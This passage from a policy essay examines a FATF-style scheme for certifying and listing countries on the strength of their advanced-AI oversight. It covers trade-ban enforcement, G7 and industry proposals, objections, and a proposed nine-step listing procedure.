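4. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries.
5. They may also stop exporting AI chips and models to uncertified countries.

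The IAIO would check whether the tutoring company's home country licenses and inspects developers properly, and would not have to test the company's chatbot. Trager and colleagues suggest that countries license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms. A thousand H100s running at 35% of their peak speed need about 33 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a data centre just above the chip threshold could train roughly one such model a month.

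The trade bans could be a condition of certification, so that a country that kept importing from uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes money and political effort, so each government would rather leave it to others, but these bans would stay in place unless governments acted together to lift them. Trager and colleagues admit that this would make the scheme harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others could follow.

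The IAIO could inspect companies on behalf of governments that can't afford their own regulator and leave the penalties to those governments. Rich countries would keep inspecting their own developers, so international inspectors would see fewer of those developers' technical secrets.

| Existing system | How it works | What the IAIO would take from it |
|---|---|---|
| FATF | Assessors rate a country's laws and their results | Checking that a government enforces its rules |
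| Civil aviation | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits countries' oversight of aviation, and other countries can refuse their planes | Making market access depend on the home country's oversight |
| Shipping | The International Maritime Organization audits countries, and ports can detain or turn away ships from those that fail | Leaving enforcement to each importing country |

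Aviation also has an equivalent of the American section 311. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks for itself whether other countries meet ICAO's standards, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country fails. A government with advanced AI could run similar checks alongside the IAIO, although Trager and colleagues warn that this might make an IAIO certificate less valuable.

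The import ban would go further than a FATF listing, which leaves banks to decide how to respond, and it would be harder to enforce than a ban on planes. A plane carries a registration, but customs officers can't tell whether a Danish toy maker wrote its assembly instructions with a model from an uncertified country. Sellers of certified timber trace it through the supply chain, and Trager and colleagues point to similar methods for marking digital files. Applying the ban first to AI services themselves would be much simpler, because app stores already know which company supplies each chatbot.

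The record of the older systems is encouraging but hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues report that accidents in civil aviation fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for some of that fall. They also cite FATF figures showing that compliance with its Recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but concede that FATF's effect on money laundering is hard to assess.

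### Proposals for a FATF for AI

In 2023 the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, argues that it could grow as FATF did, from a G7 project into a body with 40 members, including China. The AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would take the role of financial intelligence units, and regional bodies would adapt the standards to local risks. Shankar is less sure about listing countries. Governments might limit a risky country's access to advanced models or cloud services, but the G7 would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection.

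Peer review might still be useful without lists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes up a suggestion by Heim and colleagues that FATF-style reviews could align countries' rules on computing power without a treaty. Customer checks by cloud providers would be a natural subject for such reviews because they already fit national law.

The heads of three leading AI companies proposed plans in 2026, and OpenAI's is the closest to a FATF for AI. After the G7 summit in June, Sam Altman called for a US-led forum that would set standards and offer AI technology to countries and companies that follow them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a forum that would certify countries as well as companies and use access to models and markets as leverage.

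The other two plans call for assessing models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an American body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises US stockbrokers. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency like the FAA that could block a release. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed a "technology stability board" with G7 counterparts. The board would also evaluate models before release, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

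Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges the G7 to bring governments and civil society into the companies' plan and to enforce the result, as with FATF's standards. Its claim that countries that didn't comply with FATF's standards were blacklisted in financial markets is stronger than the studies of capital flows support.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and an agreement on advanced chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Trager and colleagues doubt that the IAEA's method suits AI, because the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the response is slow and highly political.

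### What a list would need

#### An agreed standard

Governments have agreed on more AI standards for companies than for themselves. Developers can voluntarily report how they follow the Hiroshima code, and the OECD published the first answers, from 19 organisations, in April 2025. Answers from 31 organisations to a revised set of questions appeared in October 2026, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it is the EU's own law, and no international AI standard resembles FATF's 40 Recommendations, which tell a government what laws and powers it must have.

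Writing such a list would be difficult but not hopeless. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost every jurisdiction covered the same four functions in similar terms, but they differed in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself, combined with a numerical threshold. The rest use a written description or the kind of content a model produces, so the same model could be covered by the rules in one country but not in another.

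A short standard could start with what American states have already agreed on. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) says the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois is safety plans with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane works for OpenAI, which would have to follow these laws and has an interest in keeping them short. Still, an assessor could check whether a country requires all three measures.

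#### Assessors able to judge it

Safety institutes from several countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and have tested models together. This experience is valuable, but it does not qualify them to judge another country's courts and inspectors, and no organization sends officials to make such assessments for AI.

The closest AI equivalent of a mutual evaluation is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information. Two of the three leaders of the programme behind it work in Beijing. The third, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, is one of Trager's co-authors, so researchers from rival countries can at least agree on what to look for. The paper says its assessment is not a ranking. The assessment also can't show whether rules work in practice,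 the test that kept Monaco on the grey list.

It found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents. A body that made such reporting compulsory today would have to list at least 17 of the 24. A list that includes most countries gives a cloud provider no reason to take special care with any one of them, so the standard would have to start with minimum requirements that many governments could soon meet.

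#### States with enough market power

The EU can set conditions for its own market, and the United States has authority over most of the large cloud companies, the app stores and the leading chip designer. The United States can also cut off access to the models themselves. SiliconANGLE reported that a Commerce Department order in June 2026 restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic briefly had to withdraw both.

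The governments with this power have not used it to support a common standard. On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway and ten companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the model host Hugging Face, committed to a shared framework for evaluating advanced models, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The United States, China, Apple, Google and Amazon did not sign. When G7 digital ministers met in October, they only named a high-level group on advanced AI as an option.

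#### Intermediaries that act on a list

Banks and data centres reacted within days to the American chip rule of November 2026, so a government list backed by penalties can change what intermediaries do. A listing for weak safety oversight would be harder to follow. The American rule requires a data centre to find out where a customer's parent company is based, but "weak oversight" gives it nothing specific to check. It might then ignore the list or drop every customer from the country.

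With an accepted safety certificate, the data centre would have something to check. The Paris declaration supports independent third-party evaluation, which could become the basis for such a certificate. It doesn't yet specify which evaluators governments will recognise, or what happens to a provider that skips the check.

#### Benefits that outweigh exclusion

A country with few AI developers loses little if others ban its chatbots, but it could lose much more if its companies and public services can no longer use the best models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane said after the June summit that common standards might become a "pathway" to continued access. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reported that the leaders also discussed access for "trusted partners",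 partly to strengthen their cyber defences.

That offer is less attractive when good substitutes exist. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so an excluded country would mostly lose a short lead. Practical help, such as the IAIO's inspection service or access to shared test results, might be a better incentive for poorer countries. A country leaving the grey list knows roughly what it hopes to regain, but nobody has yet written down what a certified country would be entitled to.

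### Objections and replies

The rivalry between the United States and China is the most serious obstacle. Altman points out that the IAEA worked while Washington and Moscow were building up their arsenals. But the nuclear powers all wanted to stop others from getting the bomb, and Trager and colleagues find that the great powers' interests in AI are more divided. They see some shared interests, such as preventing global catastrophes and keeping smaller actors from using AI to threaten the great powers. China wants a global organisation open to every country, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization.

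A group of like-minded governments could start without China, and Trager and colleagues accept this as a fallback. But listing China would probably lead to a rival list, and a country such as Malaysia, which does business with both powers, would have to satisfy two sets of assessors. A small group would do better to list only countries that have agreed to its standard, and to hold companies from elsewhere to its rules on products sold in its market.

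Countries without a vote have reason to be suspicious. Li (2026) warned in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that American strategic interests were increasingly shaping the rules. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the summit talks on AI in June. 春夏冬 reports that when G7 digital ministers met on 20 October, the same five countries joined only the discussion of protecting young people online, while the G7 and the OECD discussed AI security without them.

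Trager and colleagues would reserve some board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, whichever they are at the time, and give others to countries without such an industry. The IAEA has a similar rule for nuclear technology. This is fairer than a permanent G7 committee, though it still guarantees the strongest countries a place. The Hiroshima process's Friends Group already has a broader membership, with 69 countries and the EU in August 2026, but its members only endorse the process. Companies could also gain too much influence. Critics told Axios that certification might entrench the largest laboratories, which can afford the lawyers and technical staff it requires.

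Trager and colleagues think a well-designed ban based on international standards would probably pass WTO review. The WTO would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the ban contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. A ban on everything from one country looks weakest on that last test, because removing one dangerous app is an obvious alternative. Members would also have to apply the standard at home, since the United States was faulted in the gambling case for appearing to favour its own companies.

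WTO rules on technical barriers to trade favour international standards, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada also favours them in digital trade. But the WTO rules count a body as international only if all WTO members can join, so a standard that the G7 wrote alone would probably not get this protection.

AI may also change faster than any assessor can work. FATF's new round runs on a six-year cycle, and countries have three years to fix key weaknesses before they risk public identification, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF's fifth round procedures introduce a risk-based, time-sensitive evaluation cycle*. A developer can release several generations of models in that time. It would be best for assessors to examine lasting features, such as whether a regulator has inspectors and the power to stop a release, and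 for technical experts to revise the thresholds separately. The 10²⁴ figure from 2023 is already a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Urgent cases need quick action against the company itself.

A listed country can retaliate or find other suppliers. The brief American cut-off in June gave even allies a reason to look for alternatives. Slow, predictable listings make switching easier because they leave time to sign a contract with a Chinese cloud company, so Fishman would advise acting at once. That advice suits a government trying to weaken an enemy, but a body that wants a country to pass a law benefits if the country uses the delay to pass it. The body can limit the harm from delay by acting early against the few companies that pose the greatest danger.

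### A procedure for listing a country

The steps below assume that a group of governments has agreed on a short standard and controls at least one important chokepoint. The time limits and shares are suggestions.

1. Publish the criteria and examine members first. The criteria should be few and specific, such as a law on reporting serious incidents, an authority that can inspect developers, and evidence that it has done so. A complete failure on any one of them should be enough to start a review. FATF counts weaknesses, so a rich country with one enormous gap can avoid review.

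2. Give notice. The assessors should send the government their draft findings and evidence three months before publication, then publish its reply alongside the final version. Several governments learned of their place on the European Commission's 2019 list too late to respond, and the American chip rule took effect three days after its release.

3. Agree on one plan and allow time to complete it. A year should be enough for most countries, and the poorest should have two. FATF now gives every evaluated country a timed roadmap of its main tasks. New demands should wait for the next evaluation, because Pakistan had one task left when FATF gave it a second plan. Members should also send experts, as Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States did after ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016.

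4. Act against the company before the country. If a developer is breaking a rule now, members should name it, cite the rule, and order their app stores, card-issuing banks or cloud providers to cut it off in their markets. They should list the country only if its government repeatedly refuses to deal with such companies. This spares honest developers the treatment that banks gave Somali money-transfer companies, and it means that urgent cases need not wait for the country's plan.

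5. Protect basic access. Hospitals, schools, relief charities, security updates and customers who rent only a little computing power should keep their services. Providers should have to use a simple check for these customers and should face no penalty if they carry it out properly. FATF long left its own simpler checks optional, and cautious banks had little reason to use them.

6. Allow an appeal. A listed government should be able to take its case to a panel without members from its rivals or close allies, which rules within 60 days and publishes its reasons. A developer should get a specific reason from the provider and a way to challenge it before a regulator. FATF has no independent appeal against a listing, and Apple's termination letter to one photo-app developer did not even name the app.

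7. Set an end date. A listing should lapse after a year unless two thirds of the members vote to renew it, with the listed country and its declared rivals abstaining. This would stop a few hostile members from keeping a country listed, as FATF's consensus rule may allow. A two-thirds vote carries the opposite risk, that a large group of friends lets a country off too early. The technical limits need end dates too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes that it remains unclear which conditions should decide when limits on AI development are relaxed. One sensible test is whether anyone can already download a model with the restricted capability.

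8. Restore service. Members' own laws should drop a country on the day its listing ends, which would have spared Monaco months on the EU's list after FATF removed it. Providers should reopen accounts they closed because of the listing within 30 days, unless they have evidence against a particular customer. They should keep customers' data and model files for a year so that there is something to restore. Bank inflows recovered only partly when countries left FATF's lists.

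9. Measure over-compliance every year. Providers should report how many customers they refused or dropped in each country, and why. Auditors should also submit matched applications that differ only in the applicant's country. Counts of correspondent banks show how many relationships ended but not how many of the lost clients would have passed a proper check.

Suppose a listed country has 1,000 small developers, 40 of which would fail a proper check, and in one year cloud providers drop 240, including all 40. They have dropped 200 of the 960 sound developers, or about 21%. If providers drop 5% of similar developers in unlisted countries, the listing probably explains the other 16 percentage points, or about 150 developers. Publishing each provider's figure would show whether one company caused most of the excess. If the excess is spread across providers, the members should simplify the check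 or reduce the penalties before listing another country.
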